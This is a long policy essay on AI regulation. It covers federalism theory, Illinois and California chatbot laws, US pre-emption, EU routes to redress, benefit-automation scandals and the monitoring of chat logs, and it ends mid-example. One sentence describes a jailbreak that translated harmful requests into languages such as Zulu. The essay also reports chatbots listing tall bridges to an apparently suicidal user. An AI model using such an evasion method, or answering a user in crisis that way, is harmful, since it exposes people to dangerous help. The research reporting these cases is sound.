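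Oates assumed that a central government treats every district alike. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, dropped this assumption. A central government could then set rules of 2 and 8 itself and still take account of the spillover. Besley and Coate find that the usual disadvantages of centralisation disappear if the central government is benevolent. The remaining problem is political, since all districts share the cost of central spending and their representatives therefore want different things. The legislature may spend too much or neglect the districts outside the majority. Oates (1999), in *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism*, defended uniformity as a realistic assumption, since central officials know less about local wishes and often face political pressure to treat everybody the same.

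These economists wrote about districts, but people with different needs for AI seldom live in separate places. Every American state has deaf people, teenagers and night-shift workers. Moving a decision from Washington to Illinois replaces one rule for about 340 million people with one for nearly 13 million, who still differ in most of the ways that matter. A chatbot can apply a different setting to each user, so individual choice, rather than state law, is often the best alternative to a national rule.

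### Shared dangers and personal needs

Catastrophic risks have the largest spillovers. An epidemic engineered with a model's help would spread beyond the state or country that allowed the model, so H is very large and a common minimum, preferably an international one, is worth a lot of inconvenience. Some people still have unusual needs, such as vaccine researchers, who have to ask about dangerous viruses. An authority can make exceptions for people whose work it has checked.

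Advice, companionship, language, disability and age call for more variety. One user wants blunt medical figures and another finds them frightening. An adult may enjoy an affectionate chatbot that would be bad for a 12-year-old. These choices mostly affect the person who makes them, so H is small and the theorem favours choice if people can judge what they are choosing. Two American states have set very different limits on such uses.

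### Illinois and AI therapy

Illinois passed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Illinois General Assembly) in August 2025. Under the act, only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy in the state. They may use AI for appointments, billing and, under certain conditions, notes. AI may not communicate with clients therapeutically, detect their emotions or make therapeutic decisions. It may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Mario Treto, who heads the department that enforces the act, said that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals", according to Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*.

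The law protects people from the real danger of mistaking a program for a qualified therapist. In a study of chatbots as substitutes for therapists, Moore and colleagues (2025) told several chatbots that the user had just lost a job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres, and some of them listed bridges. A person in a crisis would find it hard to notice such a fault, so Hayek's case for leaving the decision to the individual is weaker here than usual.

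But the law may deprive people of help if they cannot afford a therapist, live far from one or need one who speaks their language. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment, in a trial with 210 adults. Over four weeks, participants with depression who used it reported that their symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent, a much larger improvement than in a group on a waiting list. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, and staff watched the conversations for signs of danger. Still, it suggests that a supervised chatbot can be much better than no treatment for patients who would otherwise get none.

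Illinois forbids even this supervised use, because its law bars therapists from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The law exempts religious counselling, support from people with similar experiences, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. These exemptions accommodate different needs, but they also favour products that make fewer claims. A developer who tests a chatbot for depression and advertises it as treatment breaks the law. Some patients will probably turn instead to an untested general chatbot, which may well fall outside the law because it is offered for conversation.

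The result fits the theory fairly well. Illinois imposed a strict uniform rule where needs vary and most of the harm falls on the user, and it gave developers no way to prove that a particular tool is safe enough. A standard for AI therapy that required trials and human supervision would protect the same patients while restricting the others less. The act also does not require anyone to count the people who go without care, so the state has no routine way to learn how much the rule harms them.

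### California and companion chatbots

California kept companion chatbots legal and varied its rules by age. Its law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), covers programs that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, simple voice assistants and video game characters that talk only about the game. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that it is a machine. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including a referral to a crisis line.

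When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. In September 2026, California added time limits for minors and a duty to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the new law, which honours Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025.

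Here a central authority set different rules for different people, as Besley and Coate said it could. Adults can still use a product that some of them value. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. A longer experiment by Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the result does not prove harm, but it suggests that the same product suits some adults better than others.

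Age is also a crude measure of need. An alert can save a teenager whose parents can help, but a teenager who is afraid of a parent may stop confiding in the chatbot once the rule is known, and may have nobody else to tell. The 2025 duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, so a company that avoids finding out has fewer duties. If the state requires age checks to close this gap, it will affect adults' privacy too.

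Some child-safety groups thought the 2025 law too weak. An earlier version required regular outside audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not. Built In reported that lawmakers also removed a duty to report how often minors expressed thoughts of suicide, and that a paediatricians' association withdrew its support over such changes. From July 2027 operators must report how many times they referred users to crisis services, but that figure will not separate minors from adults. The state has therefore given up information it would need to find out whether its rules for minors work.

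### The dispute over pre-emption

Pre-emption means a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules on a matter. In the United States, supporters of pre-emption want one national standard for AI but have repeatedly failed to get it through Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump tried another approach that December with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state laws in court. He also used it to threaten some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order's main argument is that 50 sets of rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups. It also directed officials to draft a national law that would leave state protections for children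 in place. California's rules for minors would probably survive such a law, but the Illinois therapy act, which mainly concerns adults, would not be exempt.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court had settled the question by the end of November. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

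Industry groups defend pre-emption mainly on grounds of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. About $561 billion (94 per cent) is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore does not measure what companies spend on following different rules, which is the cost that could make a uniform rule better than a minimum. The count of 131 laws does not measure that cost either, because it does not show how many of them conflict.

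Members of Congress have moved from a uniform rule towards a minimum standard. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have pre-empted state laws for three years. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) explained that state attorneys general would have shared enforcement, and could have received confidential information about developers, so that enforcement did not rely on Washington alone. In July, the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of this draft, narrowed the ban to state laws that impose new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors and regulate deployers and users. This division closely follows Oates's reasoning, since it sets national rules for dangers that cross borders and leaves uses that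 affect particular people to local rules.

The July version still stopped states from going further on catastrophic risk. In November Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand, as in the last row of the table. One practical problem is deciding which law is more protective. A state might require an audit every six months from any qualified firm, while the federal law requires a yearly audit from a government-assigned firm. A developer could spend years in court over which is stricter.

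Governments also learn by trying different policies. Economists call this laboratory federalism, one of the subjects Oates surveyed. Once yearly audits begin in Illinois, for example, officials can learn whether the audits reveal anything that California's company reports miss. That comparison would have been impossible if Congress had banned state AI laws in 2025.

### A state standard for answers

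In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should give accurate answers and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma.

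A government may reasonably decide what its own staff use, and the order expresses reluctance to regulate models on the private market. The exception for judgements that a user requests also leaves room for choice. But a developer that wants government contracts may find it simplest to train one model for all its customers. Officials would then influence the answers everybody gets. They also have to decide what counts as neutral, and an order that singles out one side's ideas as dogma will not persuade that side that officials can judge this fairly.

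The December order extended the argument to state laws. It claims that Colorado's original ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The law firm ZwillGen called this a notable reversal, since the Federal Trade Commission had earlier treated biased algorithms as a legal risk for companies. A lender whose model refuses some groups more often could thus face objections from a state if it leaves the model alone and from the federal government if it corrects the results. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to settle the conflict with a national standard that keeps child safety and transparency but excludes "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

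People disagree about politics more than about almost anything else they ask a chatbot, and one person's preference for conservative or progressive answers does little direct harm to others. Oates's reasoning implies that political slant is a poor subject for a uniform rule, whichever party writes it, and China's content test shows how far such a rule can go. A uniform rule suits factual errors better. If a chatbot gives thousands of people the wrong voting date, it can change an election for everybody, and an authority can check the date without taking a political position.

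### How an authority can learn what people need

Officials can ask people what they need, and the cheapest way is a public consultation. In late 2024, Britain's government asked how copyright law should treat the training of AI and received more than 11,500 responses. Of those who answered through its online form, 88 per cent wanted developers to obtain licences in all cases, while 3 per cent supported the government's preferred option. The consultation later led ministers to drop that preference. But respondents were self-selected, and writers and musicians had more reason to answer than the average chatbot user.

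Consultation on a draft law draws an even narrower group. Trahan and Obernolte revised the FRONTIER Act for seven weeks after publishing their June draft, and a supporter quoted by Capitol Releases praised them for closing gaps and tightening deadlines, which are improvements that specialists notice. A person who relies on a chatbot to read letters aloud is unlikely to comment on a section about incident reports.

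Citizens' assemblies correct for this by inviting people at random and giving them time to hear experts and discuss. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 random numbers, and 447 people then met online in small groups to discuss AI and false information. They supported making platforms more responsible for fraudulent advertisements, and in July the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers' identities. The government was already worried about fraud, so the discussion was probably not the law's only cause.

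Random selection represents large groups better than small ones. In an assembly of 100 people, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population has a 37 per cent chance of having no members. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but they first have to know which groups matter for the question, which is part of what they hoped to learn from the assembly.

Anthropic trains its models with a constitution, a written list of principles, and has tried asking the public directly what one should contain. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's. The researchers turned the most widely supported principles into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own, and trained a small model on it. This model did as well in language and mathematics as a similar model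 trained on Anthropic's constitution, and it showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, including disability.

The public version included a principle missing from Anthropic's, about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. A majority can therefore recognise a minority's need when somebody raises it. But the researchers looked for statements that people with different opinions could all accept, and left out divisive ones, such as whether individual freedom should come before the common good. Their method is good at finding a common minimum, but much less useful for learning where people would want their chatbots to differ.

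### Whether companies serve minorities better

Companies know more about their users than officials do, and they can change a product within days. Users can also choose a chatbot's tone, give it standing instructions or switch to a competitor. Companies can therefore serve widely shared tastes better than a law could.

Yet a company also sets one default for millions of people, and most of them never change it. Suppose that 90 of 100 users want a strictness of 2 and the other 10 want 8. If a user's loss is the squared distance between the default and the setting they want, the default with the smallest total loss is 2.6. Each of the 90 then loses 0.36, and each of the 10 loses 29.16, 81 times as much. The 10 bear nine tenths of the total loss even though the company has chosen the best single setting. It will add another setting only if those 10 bring in enough money to pay for it.

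Scott also wrote that large companies impose uniformity as states do, except that for companies simplification has to be profitable. Studies of language models give some support to this view. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models of the time with American opinion surveys and found that they represented some groups poorly, including widowed people and those over 65. Yong and colleagues (2023) got past GPT-4's safeguards with 79 per cent of harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in English. Those models are old, but a developer with few Zulu-speaking customers still has little commercial reason to test in Zulu.

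Law and business can also fail the same person. In 2023, blind people testing Be My Eyes, an app that used an OpenAI model to describe photographs, found that it had stopped describing faces. OpenAI was worried about privacy and about laws, including one in Illinois, that require consent to use biometric data. Those laws protect the people in the photograph, but neither the lawmakers nor the company had at first provided for a blind person who wanted to know whether a friend was smiling, which an app can describe without identifying anyone.

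Central rules have sometimes served a minority that the market neglected. Until the early 1990s, deaf Americans who wanted captions on television usually had to buy a separate decoder, because manufacturers saw little profit in building one into every set. In 1990 Congress required built-in decoders in all but the smallest new sets, starting in July 1993. The same rule applied to every manufacturer, and viewers could turn captions on or off themselves, so officials did not need to know who was deaf. A regulator could similarly require chatbot developers to test their safeguards in every language they advertise, or to offer every user a setting that works with a screen reader.

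## How one person gets an answer

Congress required caption decoders in almost every new television, so deaf viewers could benefit without each having to ask for help. A person harmed by an AI system, however, usually has to start alone, by working out which office is responsible and asking it for redress. Two hypothetical cases in the European Union show what this process can achieve. In the first, a borrower applies online for a €5,000 loan, and an automated score rejects her within seconds. In the second, a patient asks the asthma chatbot from the earlier example for help, follows its advice to wait two days, and ends up in intensive care.

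### A loan refused by a score

The borrower's main protection is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is older than the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by computer that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the borrower give her side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Under Article 15 she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

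Lenders could once easily avoid Article 22 by claiming that an employee had made the decision and that a credit agency had merely supplied a number. The Court of Justice of the EU largely ended this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The borrower first writes to the lender, which has one month to answer, or three if the request is complicated. If the answer doesn't help, she can complain to the national data protection authority, which can order the lender to explain the decision, correct her data or have a human review the case. It can also fine the lender. The authority must tell her within three months how her complaint is progressing, but the GDPR sets no deadline for a decision. The authority cannot make the lender grant the loan, and she has to go to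 court for compensation.

A newer law on consumer credit goes a little further, because it applies whenever a credit check involves automated processing, even if a human makes the final decision. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, the borrower can get an explanation, give her point of view and request a review of both the credit check and the refusal. The review can still end in another refusal. Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported that EU countries had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. The directive takes effect through national laws, so a borrower may have to wait if her country is late in passing its own.

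### Five years over a €10 phone contract

The leading case on these rights is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her unable to afford it. According to the judgment, the data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019.

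The agency then gave the customer no further information. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to do so because it thought the agency had already told her enough. The agency's information suggested that her credit standing was very good, but it had told the phone company the opposite. She sued again, and the Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, five years and four months after she had won.

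The Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests explaining how far different data would have changed the result. A lender might tell a borrower that it would have approved the loan if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. If she has lived there for ten years, she can tell that the lender has the wrong length of residence and needs to correct it.

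A company that claims a trade secret must now show the protected information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria can no longer exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. The authority or court can also check whether the company's explanation is true by comparing it with the real formula, which an individual cannot do.

The GDPR itself may change. National governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) criticises that position for protecting trade secrets while weakening data protection. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the borrower keeps her current rights for now.

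### What the AI Act adds and what the EU postponed

When a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 of the AI Act gives that person a right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). Systems for judging individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). A lender cannot avoid this duty by having an employee confirm each refusal, because under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement does not change a system's classification (Kowalski, *AI Act*, 2026).

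The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for this right. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it says explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 does not itself entitle anyone to a new decision, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to an essay published by the research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right and the article covers only high-risk systems.

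The right to an explanation may also be hard to use before December 2027. In July 2026, the European Union's omnibus law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scores. Article 86, which contains the right, is in a different chapter, and the law firm White & Case confirms in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay is limited to Chapter III, so the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a lender can argue that it doesn't have to explain anything until those rules apply. They also include the duty to tell people that such a system is involved, and borrowers who don't know about the system are unlikely to ask about it.

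The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that doesn't change its scoring system could therefore argue that Article 86 never applies to that system. The GDPR has no such exemption, which is another reason for the borrower to rely on it.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the office that polices products on sale. Complaints about lenders go to the national financial supervisor, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 74*. The supervisor can demand documents and training data, require changes and impose penalties. But authorities only have to take complaints "into account", according to Mishcon de Reya's text of *Article 85*. They don't have to decide the borrower's case, and the article sets no deadline.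 Lawmakers thought that other laws already provided effective remedies, according to the European Commission's text of *Recital 170*, but the Austrian case casts doubt on that.

### A patient harmed by a chatbot

The patient first has to find out whether the same company made the chatbot and the model behind it. If so, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT, she can complain to the EU's AI Office. The asthma chatbot runs on another developer's model, so her complaint belongs with a national authority, which may be difficult to find. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* listed only eight countries with a contact point this summer, the same number as in March.

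For complaints that do belong with the AI Office, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* asks for a name, contact details, the country and a detailed description of the suspected breach. The complainant gets a reference number, and the office will tell her if it is not responsible for handling the complaint. She cannot use the form to allege that a developer broke the rules for general-purpose models, for example by failing to assess large-scale risks.

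Article 89 reserves that kind of complaint for downstream providers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model. The health company could use it if the developer had withheld technical information the company was entitled to, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The company is best placed to help the patient, but it has good reason not to complain, because it would be accusing a supplier it depends on. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* also points out that the company must give its name, that the developer can obtain access to the file, and that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file.

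An investigation can lead to a safer chatbot, but it does not pay the patient's bills, and any fines the AI Office collects go into the EU budget. The omnibus gives the office four months to tell a national authority whether it will take up a referral, but sets no such deadline for answering an individual.

The GDPR gives the patient some help with evidence. She can demand a copy of her conversations, which she should normally receive within a month, and then sue for compensation. Article 22, which covers automated decisions about a person, probably does not apply to a chatbot's advice. A new EU law on defective products covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not require the patient to prove that the company was careless, and it lets a court presume a defect if the company refuses to hand over evidence.

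The company may reply that wrong advice is information, not a defective product. In 2021 the Court of Justice accepted this argument in a case about a newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The argument is harder to apply to a chatbot, because it writes its advice for one patient and the fault lies in software, which the new law expressly covers.

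| Office | Who can use it | What it can order | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | The borrower; the patient if the company withholds her conversations | Disclosure, corrected data, human review of the loan decision, a fine | News within three months; none for a decision |
| Financial supervisor | The borrower | Changes to the scoring system, a fine | None under Article 85 |
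| AI Office or national AI authority | The patient, depending on who built the chatbot | Changes to the chatbot, its withdrawal, a fine | None for an individual's complaint |
| Civil court | Both | Compensation | None; often takes years |

### The American route through the courts

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, an American lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must either give specific reasons or tell her how to get them. If the reason is an error in her credit file, the credit agency normally has another 30 days to investigate it. She can sue if the lender or the agency breaks these rules.

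She can also complain to her state's attorney general, who represents the public and chooses which cases to take. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, after alleging that Earnest's automated model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage and that the lender gave some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusals. An attorney general can change how a lender treats everybody, but may never reply to a borrower with an unusual problem.

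People harmed by chatbots mostly depend on lawsuits, the gravest of which concern deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had close business ties with the company. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Garcia and several other families agreed to settle in January 2026, about 15 months after she sued. The settlement spared the families a trial, but it also meant there was no final ruling on whether the companies were liable.

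The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and that the company's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages without anyone stepping in. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, four of them over deaths.

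A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages and test results, which an Article 85 complaint does not entitle anybody to see. A lawsuit can also influence a product before the court rules. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, though other pressures may have contributed. But lawyers who are paid only if they win choose cases with large damages. The asthma patient might find a lawyer because she was in intensive care, while somebody who lost two days' wages after bad advice probably would not.

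### Where the official's judgement went

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) helps explain why a central administration can miss a case that an official who meets the person would notice. Lipsky, a political scientist, studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face. They need discretion because the situations they handle are too varied for any rulebook. If a claimant's form is missing because the husband who has it is in hospital, a welfare worker can wait a week for it. Lipsky argued that such decisions together are, in effect, the policy that people experience.

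Lipsky acknowledged that these officials develop shortcuts because they have too many cases and too little time, and that some favour people they find sympathetic or easy to help. An automated system can treat people more equally than a tired or prejudiced official.

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had changed this discretion, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. At first, officials worked through screens that guided their decisions. Later, the computer handled most cases from start to finish, and officials dealt mainly with exceptions and public enquiries. The discretion moved to the people who design the system, because they have to translate a vague law into exact rules. A programmer who decides that a form is late after 14 days makes that decision for everybody, including the claimant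 with a husband in hospital, whom the programmer never meets.

The designers of a credit score choose the data, the target and the cut-off, and the employee who answers the phone may be unable to change the result. An inspector who wants to help many borrowers should therefore examine the design as well as individual refusals. Two government systems show how much harm design errors can cause.

### The Dutch and Australian benefit scandals

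From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious errors in claiming childcare benefits. Under its all-or-nothing approach, a family that had received €10,000 but failed to pay €200 of its own share of the costs could have to repay the whole €10,000. From 2013 the authority also chose which claims to check with a self-learning model that used foreign nationality as a risk factor. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

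The national ombudsman criticised the authority in August 2017. The highest administrative court stopped supporting the all-or-nothing approach in October 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000, but many were still waiting for full compensation in 2025.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, wrongly spread people's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging made it look as if she had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system then claimed back benefits she had been entitled to, unless she could prove the calculation wrong with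 payslips that might be years old.

The scheme raised about 1.7 billion dollars of unlawful debts against more than 430,000 people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against debts based on averaging in several cases, but the government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. It did not concede in court until November 2019, and it announced refunds the following year. People who appealed could get their own debts cancelled, but the same error kept producing new ones.

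In these cases, states were using automation rather than monitoring AI, and Robodebt's error did not involve AI, so they are weak evidence about how well officials would inspect an AI developer. They do show that a design error can reach hundreds of thousands of people, and that it is hard for any one of them to disprove a calculation that an institution trusts. An AI authority could repeat the Australian mistake if it settled complaints one by one without checking whether they had a common cause.

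The scandals are also a reason for an independent body to inspect the state's own systems. The omnibus gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring their older high-risk systems into line with the AI Act, nearly three years longer than a lender has for a new high-risk system.

### Human review, ombudsmen and group claims

Human review helps only if the reviewer can see what went wrong and has the authority to change the decision. Dutch officials checked the claims that the model selected, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they received no information about why a claim had been given a high risk score. A reviewer without that information may assume that the score is justified.

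Reviews help only the people who ask for them. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 2,000 applicants a year and one in twenty asks for a review. Even if the reviewers correct every mistake they see, they help 100 people and leave 1,900 without a loan. To help the others, the lender would have to search for similar refusals whenever a review revealed a fault in its scoring, and a supervisor could require it to do so.

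Ombudsmen can look for such patterns at no cost to the complainant, but many can only recommend a remedy. The Dutch ombudsman's 2017 report called for compensation for about 230 families, but most waited years for it. In Australia, the ombudsman examined Robodebt the same year without settling whether it was lawful, and a royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office. Financial ombudsmen often have more power. Britain's can award compensation that binds the lender if the customer accepts the decision. In the EU, approved bodies that settle consumer disputes should normally decide within 90 days of receiving the complete file, though not all of them can bind a lender. A body with binding powers is likely to be the borrower's best route.

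Group claims make small losses worth pursuing. If a faulty credit score costs 5,000 borrowers €300 each, none of them will spend €3,000 on a lawyer, but a joint case costing €300,000 comes to €60 each. Since July 2026, consumer organisations in the EU can bring such cases over breaches of the AI Act, under existing rules on collective actions.

Robodebt's victims won refunds and 112 million dollars in compensation through a group claim, and the government agreed in 2025 to pay another 475 million. The original compensation averaged less than 300 dollars a person and could not reflect how differently the debts had affected them. A group claim has some of the weaknesses of a uniform rule, but most of these people would otherwise have received no compensation.

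### Appeals to the company

An appeal to the company can be much faster than any of these. A lender can correct an address and recalculate a score the same day, and a developer can repair a chatbot before an authority has opened the complaint. But the company judges its own conduct, and it may save money by rejecting the appeal.

In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly first and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow this, and offered him a 200-dollar voucher. Moffatt took the case to an online small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where he had to show what the chatbot had told him but did not need to know how it worked. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian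 dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

A company can pay for an independent appeal body, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Such a panel can hear very few of the people who appeal. By the end of 2021 the board had received more than a million appeals, and it published 20 decisions that year. It overruled Meta in 14 of them, which shows that an independent panel can disagree with the company that funds it. The board deliberately chose difficult cases, so these figures do not show how often Meta was wrong.

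For ordinary disputes, the law could set a deadline for the company to answer and let the person go to a low-cost tribunal afterwards. This would combine the speed of an internal appeal with an independent decision. The tribunal could send its rulings to the market surveillance authority, which could look for the same fault in other cases. This arrangement would suit the borrower and somebody like Moffatt, but the asthma patient would still need a court, because a small-claims tribunal could not award the cost of intensive care or decide a dispute between medical experts.

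## Monitoring what people say to AI systems

Moffatt knew that Air Canada owed him money, so he could bring his own case. A woman whose former boyfriend is telling a chatbot how he will kill her cannot complain about a conversation she has never seen. To protect her, somebody has to look at what he typed. But people also tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so monitoring these conversations intrudes on them far more than inspecting a company's agents or safety tests does.

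### From a flagged message to the police

OpenAI described its procedure for monitoring users in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Software first scans their messages and behaviour with tools such as classifiers and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. When the software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to investigators, who rate the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Banned users can appeal to the company.

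In October OpenAI announced milder steps. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

ChatGPT shows suicidal users helplines and encourages them to contact someone they trust. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring such cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

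Anthropic also reports some users to the police. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two conversations that the company reported within six weeks, and found no published threshold for reporting them. In one case, the company was judging an alleged threat against its own chief executive.

US federal law leaves most of these decisions to the companies. They must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. For threats of violence, the Stored Communications Act allows but does not require a company to give the police a user's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury.

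The European Union goes further by requiring hosting services to report some threats. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities when it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Social networks are clearly hosting services, but it is less clear whether chatbots are. The Act also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor users, so a company must report such information if it becomes aware of it but does not have to search for it.

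### Why most alarms are false

Chatbot users who are planning to kill someone are hard to find because they are so rare. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, is a real threat in a given week, and that a detector flags 99 per cent of these people and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would find 1,188 of the threats and miss 12, but it would also flag about 1.2 million innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

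In general, the share of flags that are right is

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of users who are real threats, t is the share of threats that the detector flags, and f is the share of innocent users that it flags. A perfect t would add only 12 correct flags in the example. Halving f would remove 600,000 false ones.

Human reviewers can remove many more false alarms. If they spend five minutes on each flagged user, they need about 100,000 hours a week, the work of 2,500 full-time staff. If they clear 99 per cent of the innocent people and recognise 90 per cent of the real threats, the police receive about 13,000 names a week, of which 8 per cent belong to real threats.

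The company could also raise the detector's threshold so that it flags only more explicit messages. Suppose the detector then flags 60 per cent of real threats but only one innocent user in 100,000.

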